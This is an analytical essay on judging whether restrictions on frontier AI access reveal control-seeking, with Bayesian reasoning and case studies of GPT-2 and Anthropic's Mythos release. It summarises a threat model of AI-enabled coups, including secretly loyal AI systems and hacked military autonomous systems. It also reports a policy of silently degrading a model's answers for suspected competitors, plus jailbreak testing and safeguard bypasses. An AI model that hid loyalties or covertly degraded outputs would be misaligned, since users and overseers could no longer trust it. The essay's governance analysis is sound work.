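# When safety practice itself narrows access to frontier AI: judging whether a restriction signals control-seeking

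## Why narrowing access is read as a warning sign, and the objection to it

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide who may use them, for what, and how soon. In 2026 some of these decisions became much more restrictive. In April the US developer Anthropic released a model called Mythos, at first only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a US foreign-policy think tank, links the reaction to Mythos to a wider American turn towards central control of powerful AI. A *narrowing of access* here means that, compared with earlier practice, fewer people can use such models, they can do less with them, or they have to wait longer to get them.

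Narrowing access to frontier AI can be read as an early sign of *control-seeking*, meaning restricting others' access to a capability in order to gain power from holding it exclusively, whatever the stated reason. The objection is that ordinary safety practice also deliberately narrows access. A company that sincerely fears misuse could publish the same announcement as one that wants the capability for itself.

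### Models, weights and three safety practices

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, counts a model as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are in practice a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

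Most users of frontier models never hold that file. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a developer who hosts a model this way can monitor use, cap the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The copy's new owner can also retrain it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with public weights, for less than $200 of computing. The developer cannot recall the copies either. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that a poor access decision in one place creates risks everywhere, and that these may be permanent.

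Hosting is therefore the safer arrangement for a dangerous model. A developer seeking control would also choose it, because it can use every power it has to stop a criminal against a rival or a critic too.

Three safety practices build on this control.

- *Staged release* means giving a model first to a few users and then to more, in steps. Anthropic's April release of Mythos, under the name Project Glasswing, was a first step of this kind. It let the chosen companies look for holes in their own systems and patch them.
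- *Capability gating* means blocking certain abilities of a released model for most users and opening them to vetted ones. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards on top. As the Stimson Center describes it, requests that set off the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice of the switch.
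- *Weight security* means protecting the weights from theft or copying. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. Strict weight security can leave very few people, even among a developer's own staff, able to touch the model itself.

### How exclusive access could become power

The case for treating narrower access as a warning sign starts from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. The paper is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

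"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty, which then spread into important institutions. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities most useful for a coup. The first two are most dangerous once governments and armies use AI on a large scale. Exclusive access can be dangerous even without such use, so anyone who wants an early warning has good reason to watch who has access.

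The underlying thought is about balance. If everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check, and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. The danger lies in the gap between those who have the best AI and those who do not. Forethought's account of how the gap opens, and of what could follow, runs roughly like this:

1. The number of organisations at the frontier shrinks. Training costs rise, or one developer's AI speeds up its own research and leaves the others behind, or a government merges several projects into one.
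2. Inside the organisations that remain, fewer people get full access. Ordinary employees lose it as models become more dangerous, or as AI takes over their jobs. A chief executive or a head of state may demand an exemption, on grounds such as productivity, legal liability or national security.
3. Those who still have access use it while nobody else can match them. They might have AI systems design and build weapons in secret, with no human workers who could blow the whistle. They might hack autonomous systems that the army already fields. Or they might take a slower route, with better propaganda and better legal strategy than their opponents, and wear down the checks on their power.
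4. They take control. This need not require most of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other units from intervening.

Exclusive access also contributes to the other two risk factors. An executive with sole use of the best research AI could build secret loyalties into AI systems that outside auditors lack the tools to find.

In this account, access can narrow without anyone wanting power at the outset, and safety restrictions are one ordinary cause. Forethought expects that developers will probably keep the most powerful capabilities from the public "for safety reasons" and release even the less dangerous ones late. Developers already use models internally for months before release. If AI progress speeds up sharply, the same delay will mean a much larger capability gap between internal and public models.

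Exclusive access could do less by itself than the summary above may suggest. When Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked whether it would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup, Davidson answered that this was "a lot less clear" than the route through loyal military AI. Davidson thought the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on how to put loyal systems in place. So narrowing access would come early in a long series of steps toward a coup.

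Davidson also said in that interview that an AI company has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in the development process to get it. A government that wants exclusive control therefore has to do something others might notice, while a company only has to refrain from sharing.

Forethought's argument is mainly about what exclusive access makes possible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to have the means. If so, even a restriction adopted in good faith could raise the risk, so the danger of exclusive access doesn't establish a bad motive. Reading a restriction as a sign of control-seeking takes a further inference, from what a company or government did to why it did it, and the objection is to that inference.

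### The objection, strong and weak

Set out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Staged release, capability gating and weight security all narrow access. That is how they work.
2. A company or government that sincerely fears a dangerous capability will adopt some or all of them.
3. A control-seeker will want similar restrictions, and can give the same reasons in public.
4. The capabilities that most justify a restriction are also the ones most worth monopolising, so both motives will tend to be strongest in the same cases.
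5. Therefore a narrowing of access does not tell an observer which motive lies behind it.

The second premise has good support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by the end of 2026 the concern had grown, with some staff at the two companies fearing that some models are too dangerous ever to release. If they are right, concern for safety alone could justify withholding a model permanently, which is the most extreme way to narrow access. But a model withheld from the public may still run inside the company that built it, and then the safest decision about release also produces the most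 exclusive access.

The fourth premise weakens the warning sign most. Dangerous capability is a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes them look linked. If restrictions and power grabs did turn out to go together, that could be because restrictions reflect a desire for power, or because very capable models prompt both caution and ambition.

The conclusion can mean two things, and people who raise the objection do not always say which. In its strong form, a narrowing is no evidence of control-seeking at all. That is true only if a narrowing is exactly as probable from a sincere actor as from a control-seeker (a likelihood ratio of 1). The premises show that both would restrict access, but not that both would do so equally often, equally far, for equally long, or with the same people exempt. Forethought, for instance, asks for security measures that hold even against a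 developer's most senior executives. A developer that fears misuse has some reason to accept such limits, while a chief executive who wants exclusive control has strong reason to avoid them. The strong form would also be very convenient for a control-seeker, which does not make it false but is a reason to check it carefully.

The weak form of the objection holds that narrowing access is only weak evidence of control-seeking until an observer knows more about the restriction. This follows, or nearly follows, from the premises. A critic therefore cannot conclude that a company is seeking control just because it reduced access. But the details of a restriction could still be informative, so a company cannot answer a question about a particular restriction just by saying that safety practice restricts access in general.

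### Critics of concentration who accept the dangers

Kembery and colleagues warned in 2024 that careless access could increase the risks from AI and that overly restrictive access could centralise power. The companies that restrict access did not invent this difficulty. Forethought recommends that dangerous capabilities not be public, but that no single actor have sole use of them either. It says developers should share them with trusted outsiders such as auditors, government AI safety institutes and both branches of government. Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring what they do. Apart from the monitoring, this is fairly close to Project Glasswing, the most conspicuous narrowing of access in 2026. Forethought recommended it a year before the project existed, while also warning about exclusive access.

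Glasswing also drew the opposite worry. Fortune (2026) observed in April that the limited release put unusual power in the hands of one company, which was in effect choosing who could use one of the most advanced models, even though it said it was consulting the US government. The Stimson Center wrote that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for a first-of-its-kind model, and it found no malice in the decision. But it warned that the restriction set a precedent that less friendly companies could later use to control who gets AI and what answers it gives them.

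The computer scientist Andy Konwinski goes further in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a June 2026 essay. Konwinski also accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable, but objects to a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do the most advanced work only if a handful of private companies let them. Konwinski's example, from the same month, is an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to silently degrade its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed course after researchers protested, but Konwinski still objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Konwinski proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, arguing in part that safety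 improves when more people can find the errors.

Konwinski's case does not depend on anyone's motive. Konwinski describes many leaders of the frontier companies as thoughtful and serious, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". Even if concentration is a problem either way, it is still worth asking whether a restriction signals control-seeking, probably mainly because motive helps to predict what happens next. Developers who restrict access sincerely should loosen the restriction once defenders have caught up, and they have less reason to resist outside checks, whereas a control-seeker will look for a new justification when the old one expires. Motive also affects how others should respond. Treating a careful developer as a usurper could teach other developers that caution brings only suspicion, and push them to release dangerous models sooner.

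For anyone who accepts the weak form, the judgement has a natural order. The first step is to ask how much the narrowing alone can show, since safety and control-seeking motives both predict it. The second is to establish the *baseline*, the restriction that a sincere safety motive alone would lead one to expect in the circumstances, which differs between staged release, capability gating and weight security. It makes sense to examine how a company or government made and maintains the restriction only after these two steps, and then to ask which features of that procedure a control-seeker could not easily copy. The answer will often still be uncertain, and the last step is to decide whether to act anyway.

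## Working out how much a restriction can show

A restriction is evidence of control-seeking only to the extent that a company seeking control is more likely to impose it than a company that isn't. Judging this requires an estimate of both probabilities, but critics of an AI company often estimate only the first. They reason that a company that wanted exclusive control would hold back its best model, and that this company has done so. Both claims can be true and add little to the suspicion, because a company with no such aim might have done the same.

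### Evidence that fits every explanation

Intelligence analysts meet this problem when they try to work out what a foreign government intends. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer (1999) calls evidence *diagnostic* when it changes the relative likelihood of competing hypotheses. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help an analyst choose between them. Heuer thought analysts often miss this because they collect evidence for the explanation they favour and don't notice that most of it fits the rival explanations too.

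In one example, Heuer uses invented evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements don't help settle the question, since he might promise restraint and then retaliate, or threaten and then do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful evidence because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. A developer's announcement that it is restricting a model for safety is like Saddam's statements, because sincere developers and control-seekers would both make it.

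Heuer also warns against the reverse mistake of dismissing a hypothesis because no evidence has been found for it. A well-planned deception leaves little evidence. In 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. Finding no evidence of control-seeking is therefore reassuring only to the extent that control-seeking would have left visible traces.

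Heuer built these ideas into an eight-step procedure. Dhami et al. (2019), who tried it on fifty intelligence analysts, noted little evidence on whether such techniques work. But diagnosticity follows from probability theory, so it doesn't depend on the procedure.

### Bayes' rule and an example

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 5% becomes odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19:

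*odds of control-seeking after the restriction = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the restriction if the developer is seeking control, divided by its probability if the developer is not. With R for the restriction and C for control-seeking, that is P(R | C) / P(R | not C). A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the developer is seeking control, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

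Suppose an observer starts by thinking that 5% of frontier developers are control-seekers and the rest are sincere. (All the numbers here are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.) A control-seeker restricts any given model with probability 0.95, a little short of certainty because even a control-seeker may need the revenue from a wide release. A sincere developer restricts a dangerous model with probability 0.80 and a harmless one with probability 0.10. Among 2,000 developers, 100 of them control-seekers, that gives:

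| Model | Control-seekers who restrict (of 100) | Sincere developers who restrict (of 1,900) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of control-seeking, given a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 1,520 | 1.19 | 5.9% |
| Harmless | 95 | 190 | 9.5 | 33% |

For the dangerous model, odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 16, so the observer has learned almost nothing. For the harmless model, the same starting odds become 1 to 2. Control-seekers behave identically in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from how sincere developers behave.

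This also limits how much a restriction can show. If sincere developers restrict dangerous models 80% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25, because its top cannot exceed 1. Even if a critic is certain that a control-seeker would restrict, the 5% rises only to 6.2%. An observer should therefore put most of the effort into estimating the baseline, which is what a sincere developer would have done.

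The company's five restrictions may be little more evidence than one would be, because a single fear of misuse can produce all five. If they were independent, each with a ratio of 1.19, together they would raise the 5% to 11%. Heuer similarly points out that it is easy to draw up a long list of evidence that is consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis.

A developer who takes a real risk for the sake of openness gives better evidence about its motives than one who takes the safe course. In the example, 5 of the 100 control-seekers release a dangerous model widely, against 380 of the 1,900 sincere developers. The ratio is about 0.25, so a wide release lowers the probability that a developer is a control-seeker from 5% to 1.3%. This is no reason to release a dangerous model.

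The strong form of the objection, which requires a ratio of exactly 1, may therefore be nearly right for the most dangerous models, but it is probably far from right for harmless ones. Observers can agree on the ratio, which is the part worth arguing about in public, even if they disagree about the company. For example, after the restriction of a dangerous model, an observer who starts at 1% and one who starts at 20% can apply the same ratio and end at 1.2% and 23%.

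Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April 2026 looks close to the first row of the table. The company's own warning about cyberattacks, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), would be weak evidence of danger on its own. But *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos carried out multi-stage attacks and found and exploited vulnerabilities by itself. With that much outside evidence of danger, the first restriction is very weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, in either direction.

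### Danger as confounder and as explanation

Dangerous capability is a confounder because it strengthens both the case for caution and the temptation to seek control. A restriction is also a common effect, since either danger or control-seeking can cause it. Once an observer has seen a common effect, learning about one cause changes how likely the other seems, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people about a man named Harry who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. Harry may be getting a cold or may be allergic to a cat. When he notices small paw-prints on the furniture, a cold becomes less likely, because a cat would account for the sneezing. This change is usually called *explaining away*. When a small dog then barks next door, a cold becomes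 more likely again, because the dog could have made the prints.

The same thing happens in the example above if the observer thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A sincere developer then restricts with an overall probability of 0.45, the average of 0.80 and 0.10, and the ratio is about 2.1. A restriction raises the probability of control-seeking from 5% to 10%, and the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 85%. Proof of the danger would then lower the 10% to 5.9%, while proof that the model is harmless would raise it to 33%. If someone later discredits the proof of danger, the probability of control-seeking rises again, just as the probability that Harry had a cold rose again when the dog barked.

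People who learn of one cause of an event seem to lower their estimate of how likely another cause is by less than they should, according to experiments reviewed in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). If the same is true in disputes about AI companies, critics who see good evidence of danger will tend to remain more suspicious than the evidence warrants.

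Companies should not rely too heavily on explaining away, because it occurs only under certain conditions. Henrion and Druzdzel proved exactly when it occurs for two independent causes. The probability of the effect with both causes present, multiplied by its probability with neither, must be less than the product of its probabilities with each cause present alone. In the example, the first product is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and the second is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the condition is met. But the example assumes that control-seekers restrict harmless models as often as dangerous ones, which may not be true. If they restrict harmless models only 10% of the time, as other companies do, the second product falls to 0.08 and the inequality reverses. Proof of danger then makes control-seeking slightly more probable, because control-seeking raises the chance of a restriction only when the model is dangerous.

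The theorem also assumes that danger does not make control-seeking more common, but the confounder is a reason to think it does. As Cruz and colleagues explain, when two causes tend to occur together, explaining away weakens and can even reverse. Suppose 8% of developers with a dangerous model are control-seekers, and 2% of those with a harmless one, which still averages 5%. Proof of danger now lowers the suspicion only from 10.2% to 9.4%. With 9% and 1%, it raises the suspicion slightly. So a company that proves its model dangerous shows that its restriction was reasonable, but it becomes less suspect only if such models don't attract people who want control too strongly. Nobody has good figures for how strongly they do.

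The usual way to deal with a confounder is to compare cases in which it has the same value. Here, an observer can look at how other developers treated models with similar dangerous abilities, or how the same developer treated its last such model. In the example, this gives the correct ratio for a dangerous model, 1.19, instead of the inflated 2.1 that comes from lumping dangerous and harmless models together.

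Matching cases by danger leaves several other problems. Developers run many of the danger tests themselves and choose what to publish, so the evidence used for matching may come from the developer under suspicion. A close match may not exist, because there are few frontier developers and each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Matching also corrects only the likelihood ratio. If dangerous models attract control-seekers, the developers of those models have a higher prior probability of seeking control, and matching doesn't change that.

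A fair comparison also has to include models that developers released openly. Among the restricted models in the example, half of the control-seekers' models are dangerous, compared with eight-ninths of the sincere developers'. Someone who looked only at restricted models might conclude that control-seekers prefer harmless models, even though the two groups have dangerous models equally often.

### Commercial interest and mixed motives

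The comparison so far has assumed that every developer is either a control-seeker or sincerely worried about safety, but many restrictions exist because they make or save money. Suppose that of the 2,000 developers, 100 are control-seekers, 600 act mainly from commercial interest and 1,300 act mainly from concern for safety, and that the commercial group restricts half of its harmless models. Then 525 developers restrict a harmless model: 95 control-seekers, 300 commercial developers and 130 cautious ones. The probability of control-seeking after such a restriction is 18%, down from 33% in the two-way comparison. Commercial interest is the most likely explanation, at 57%. A restriction that safety cannot justify is therefore a reason to look for a business motive before a political one, although a company could later use a profitable monopoly for political ends.

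In practice the three motives overlap. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 Stratechery essay, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic fully believes its safety reasons, and that its safety-driven policies also happen to suit its business, which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He also argues that Anthropic's leaders think nobody else takes the dangers seriously enough, so nobody else should build frontier models. He concludes from this that they want the final say over AI in general.

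Thompson infers a lot about the leaders' aims from a few company policies, and a company can decline to help its competitors without believing they should not exist. Still, the argument exposes a weakness in asking whether a developer is sincere. A developer that restricts access because it trusts only itself with the technology is sincere about safety and is also seeking control, in the sense that it wants the power that comes with exclusive possession. Evidence of its sincerity, however strong, is therefore not evidence against control-seeking.

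Because motives can combine, a restriction that the safety and control explanations predict equally well can still support both. In three experiments, reported in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2019) found people concluding that evidence predicted equally well by two explanations supports neither. They pointed out that this reasoning is valid only when exactly one of the explanations is true. If both can be true, or neither, the same evidence can make both more probable, as the restriction in the earlier example did for danger and control-seeking.

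Suppose a developer restricts access with probability 0.80 if it has either motive alone, 0.95 if it has both and 0.10 if it has neither. Suppose also that half of all developers have the safety motive, whether or not they seek control. Each motive alone makes a restriction equally likely, but a restriction still raises the probability of a control motive from 5% to about 9%, because it makes it much less likely that the developer has neither motive. The denominator of the likelihood ratio covers every developer that is not seeking control, including those with no strong reason to restrict.

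It is unclear how common the fallacy is, though the logic holds either way. *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection* (Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado) extended the work to how people choose what evidence to look for. *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision* (George and Madsen, 2023) failed to reproduce the original effect, but had only 16 participants.

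Courts have had to judge mixed motives. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars states from restricting rights for purposes the Convention does not permit. A government may detain a suspect, for example, but not to silence a critic. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), judges ask whether a restriction had an ulterior purpose and whether it also had a legitimate one. If it had both, they find a violation only if the ulterior purpose was predominant.

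The method carries over fairly well to AI restrictions, even though access to a model is not a Convention right and most developers are not states. The Court used to presume that governments acted in good faith and to look for proof of bad faith. It now tries to assess purpose objectively. Sometimes it assumes that a legitimate purpose existed and asks whether another one outweighed it. Someone judging an AI restriction can likewise assume that the danger was real, which may be impossible to check from outside, and ask whether it explains most of what the developer did.

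The leading case also shows that a restriction's purpose can change. According to Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog on the Court's work, the judges in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* held that they must look for the predominant purpose in all the circumstances as these evolve over time. Georgia had detained its former prime minister, Vano Merabishvili, before trial. Civil.ge's *ECHR Grand Chamber Ruling into Merabishvili’s Pretrial Detention Case* reports that the detention was justified at the start, but that its main purpose later became to extract information about unrelated cases, including one against a former president. A developer might likewise withhold a model for good reasons in April and keep withholding it in October because exclusivity had turned out to be useful, and an observer who judged the motive only at the announcement would miss the change.

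### Judging effects instead

Someone judging an AI restriction may prefer to ask what it does rather than why it was imposed. *When is a State's 'Hidden Agenda' Proven?*, a study of the Article 18 cases, finds that complaints about a state's real purpose raise complex problems of evidence, even when a court hears them. A company of several thousand people may not have a single purpose. It is easier to observe who has access, who lost it, and who can overturn the decision.

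Several writers on the disputes of 2026 take this approach. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* calls the restriction of Mythos sensible and Anthropic's behaviour responsible by all accounts, but raises the same worry as Fortune did about one company choosing who may use such a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, covers countries that build no frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, so almost every other country gets these models through cloud services and programming interfaces. The events of June 2026 showed that a supplier country can withdraw this access and then restore it to chosen partners. A government that depends on a foreign model for cyber defence can lose access in this way whether the people who cut it off are cautious, greedy or ambitious.

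Judging a restriction by its effects still requires an argument, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, accepts that concentrated access could give a few organisations disproportionate authority, but denies that concentration alone shows that a catastrophe will follow or that everyone else will permanently lose power. Someone who predicts either outcome must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Wide access also has effects, some of them bad, so the effects of a restriction must be compared with what would have happened without it.

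Setting motive aside has two disadvantages. Two developers who restrict the same model in the same way get the same verdict, even though their motives could help predict what each will do next. The effects that people fear from exclusive control also come late, so an observer who is watching access for an early warning loses most of its benefit by waiting for them.

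## Setting the baseline for staged release

To judge a restriction before its effects appear, an observer has to predict what a sincere developer would do. Of the three safety practices, staged release probably makes this easiest, because the developer withholds a model from most people for a while so that a few can make its wider release less dangerous. If that is the real purpose, outsiders should be able to see some of that work happening.

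### What a sincere developer would do

A sincere developer starts by naming a hazard precisely enough that others can tell whether it is growing or shrinking. The claim "This model can find exploitable flaws in widely used software" meets that standard, unlike "This model is too powerful," because independent testers can check it.

The hazard then determines who should get the model first. If the danger is attacks on software, the first users should be the people who maintain the software everyone else depends on. During the delay, these users can make a wider release safer by fixing the vulnerabilities the model can exploit, or the developer can do so by building safeguards that stop the public version from exploiting them.

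Access should widen as the hazard falls, and also once the delay no longer protects anyone. For example, if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, withholding this one mainly handicaps defenders. A sincere developer may be unable to give an end date, since nobody knows how long the repairs will take. But it should be able to say what would lead it to release the model, in terms that let outsiders recognise when that has happened.

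Departures from this pattern are evidence against the safety explanation, but some are much stronger than others. Giving very rich companies access first is weak evidence if those companies also run most of the critical software. The evidence is stronger if a wealthy investor with nothing important to defend gets the model, or if an unpaid maintainer of a vital program doesn't. Choosing users for their loyalty is a worse sign than choosing them for their wealth, because a developer that only wants money has little reason to care whether its customers are loyal. A delay with no end condition is also worrying, as is one whose condition changes whenever the developer is about to meet it. Either would let a control-seeker keep a capability to itself indefinitely while calling the arrangement temporary.

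### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case is OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), but published only a version with 124 million. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

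OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 mainly by size. Everyone got the small model immediately, while selected research partners studied the larger ones. One group found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

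That finding is hard to interpret because the danger may have been small from the start, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica of the full model in August, so by November withholding the original protected very little. Still, OpenAI named a hazard, arranged work on it and finished the release within nine months, which is close to the sincere pattern.

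Jack Clark connects this episode to the disputes of 2026. He made the public case for holding GPT-2 back, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021, as TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) recounts.

### Mythos, from 50 organisations to the public

Anthropic's release of Mythos took more steps, and more people watched it. The table gives the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Reason Anthropic gave |
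|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview | They can fix critical software before similar models spread |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | A successful attack on their code could be catastrophic |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; existing partners, to Mythos 5 | New safeguards make general release safe enough |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers, to code scans that run on Mythos 5 | Users get findings and patches but cannot prompt the model |
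| October | Vetted security teams, to Mythos 5.1 | Defenders need the most powerful tools |
| November | The public, to Fable 5.2; vetted defenders and life scientists, to Mythos 5.2 | The unblocked model could still do serious harm |

Anthropic did not choose all of this timing alone. The White House opposed expanding the programme, and in June a government order temporarily took both new models offline.

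Anthropic described the hazard in specific terms in its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control.

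Critics doubted how much of this was new. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm AISLE found that free, downloadable models could detect several of the same flaws, though AISLE had already picked out the code that contained them. Spencer Whitman, chief product officer at another security firm, Gray Swan, told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak points among millions of lines and confirming that an attacker could exploit them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. But the browser maker Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. The hazard therefore looks real,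 even if Anthropic overstated its lead. But if cheaper models come close to Mythos, the case for a long delay is weaker, because attackers can already use those models.

The first group fits the hazard fairly well because it included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, which together maintain a large share of the world's software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which it would have had less reason to do if it were selecting only for wealth. Google builds competing models, so Anthropic was not simply shutting out its rivals.

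Some members of the launch group have mixed interests. Amazon has a huge cloud business to defend, but it is also an investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, as Stratechery points out. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* lists the Pentagon as a member, and the Pentagon has reasons to attack other people's software as well as defend its own. Limiting access to a small group also did not keep the model secure. According to TechTrenches, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of the announcement.

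Anthropic gave a clearer rule for the June expansion. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. A company seeking control could have published the same criteria, but it would have had less reason to spread the capability across so many independent organisations.

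### Repairs lagged behind safeguards

During the delay, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the company's update of that date, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had separately reported 530 such flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

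The same problem lasted into the autumn. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629 of those, about one in eight. Many reports were also of little use. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. The security researcher Patrick Garrity looked at 34 reports, of which curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

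These figures leave out most of what large companies fixed in their own products. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted the serious flaws that 21 major software organisations disclosed each month. The highest monthly count before Mythos was about 490, compared with about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI warns that part of the rise may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws, and the count does not separate Mythos's contribution from that of other models. The rise is still consistent with a busy period for defenders.

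Anthropic tied public access to safeguards rather than to patching. In May it said that it would make models of this class generally available once it had built much stronger safeguards. Outsiders can partly check whether this condition for ending the restriction has been met by trying to break the safeguards. The condition also allowed a release while most of the known open-source flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic has been fairly open about this. When it announced a new cyber defence effort in October, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

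Anthropic met its condition oddly quickly. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the kind of safeguards it needed. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. Engineers could have finished testing in that week, and the company had some evidence. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the safeguards across many requests, without finding one. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial, and Thompson wrote in Stratechery that someone apparently got past the guardrails soon after launch.

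Anthropic may have relaxed its standard because it wanted to sell the model. Such a commercial motive would count against control-seeking, because a company that wants to keep a model to itself has no reason to declare its safeguards adequate too early.

### Promises and forecasts

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class at scale. It did not make Mythos Preview generally available, and within nine weeks it was offering models of that class at scale. It had also said it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and it did so with its Opus models before Fable.

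The promise of a public report is harder to judge. Anthropic committed to reporting within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. flyingpenguin's blog post *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) put the deadline at 6 July. The May update came on day 45 and covered both subjects, so on a literal reading Anthropic kept the promise early. But Anthropic called the update initial and gave mostly totals, with details to follow once users had installed the patches. It had a good reason to wait, since details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, but the delay meant that outsiders had to take most of the figures on trust, which was Schneier's main complaint.

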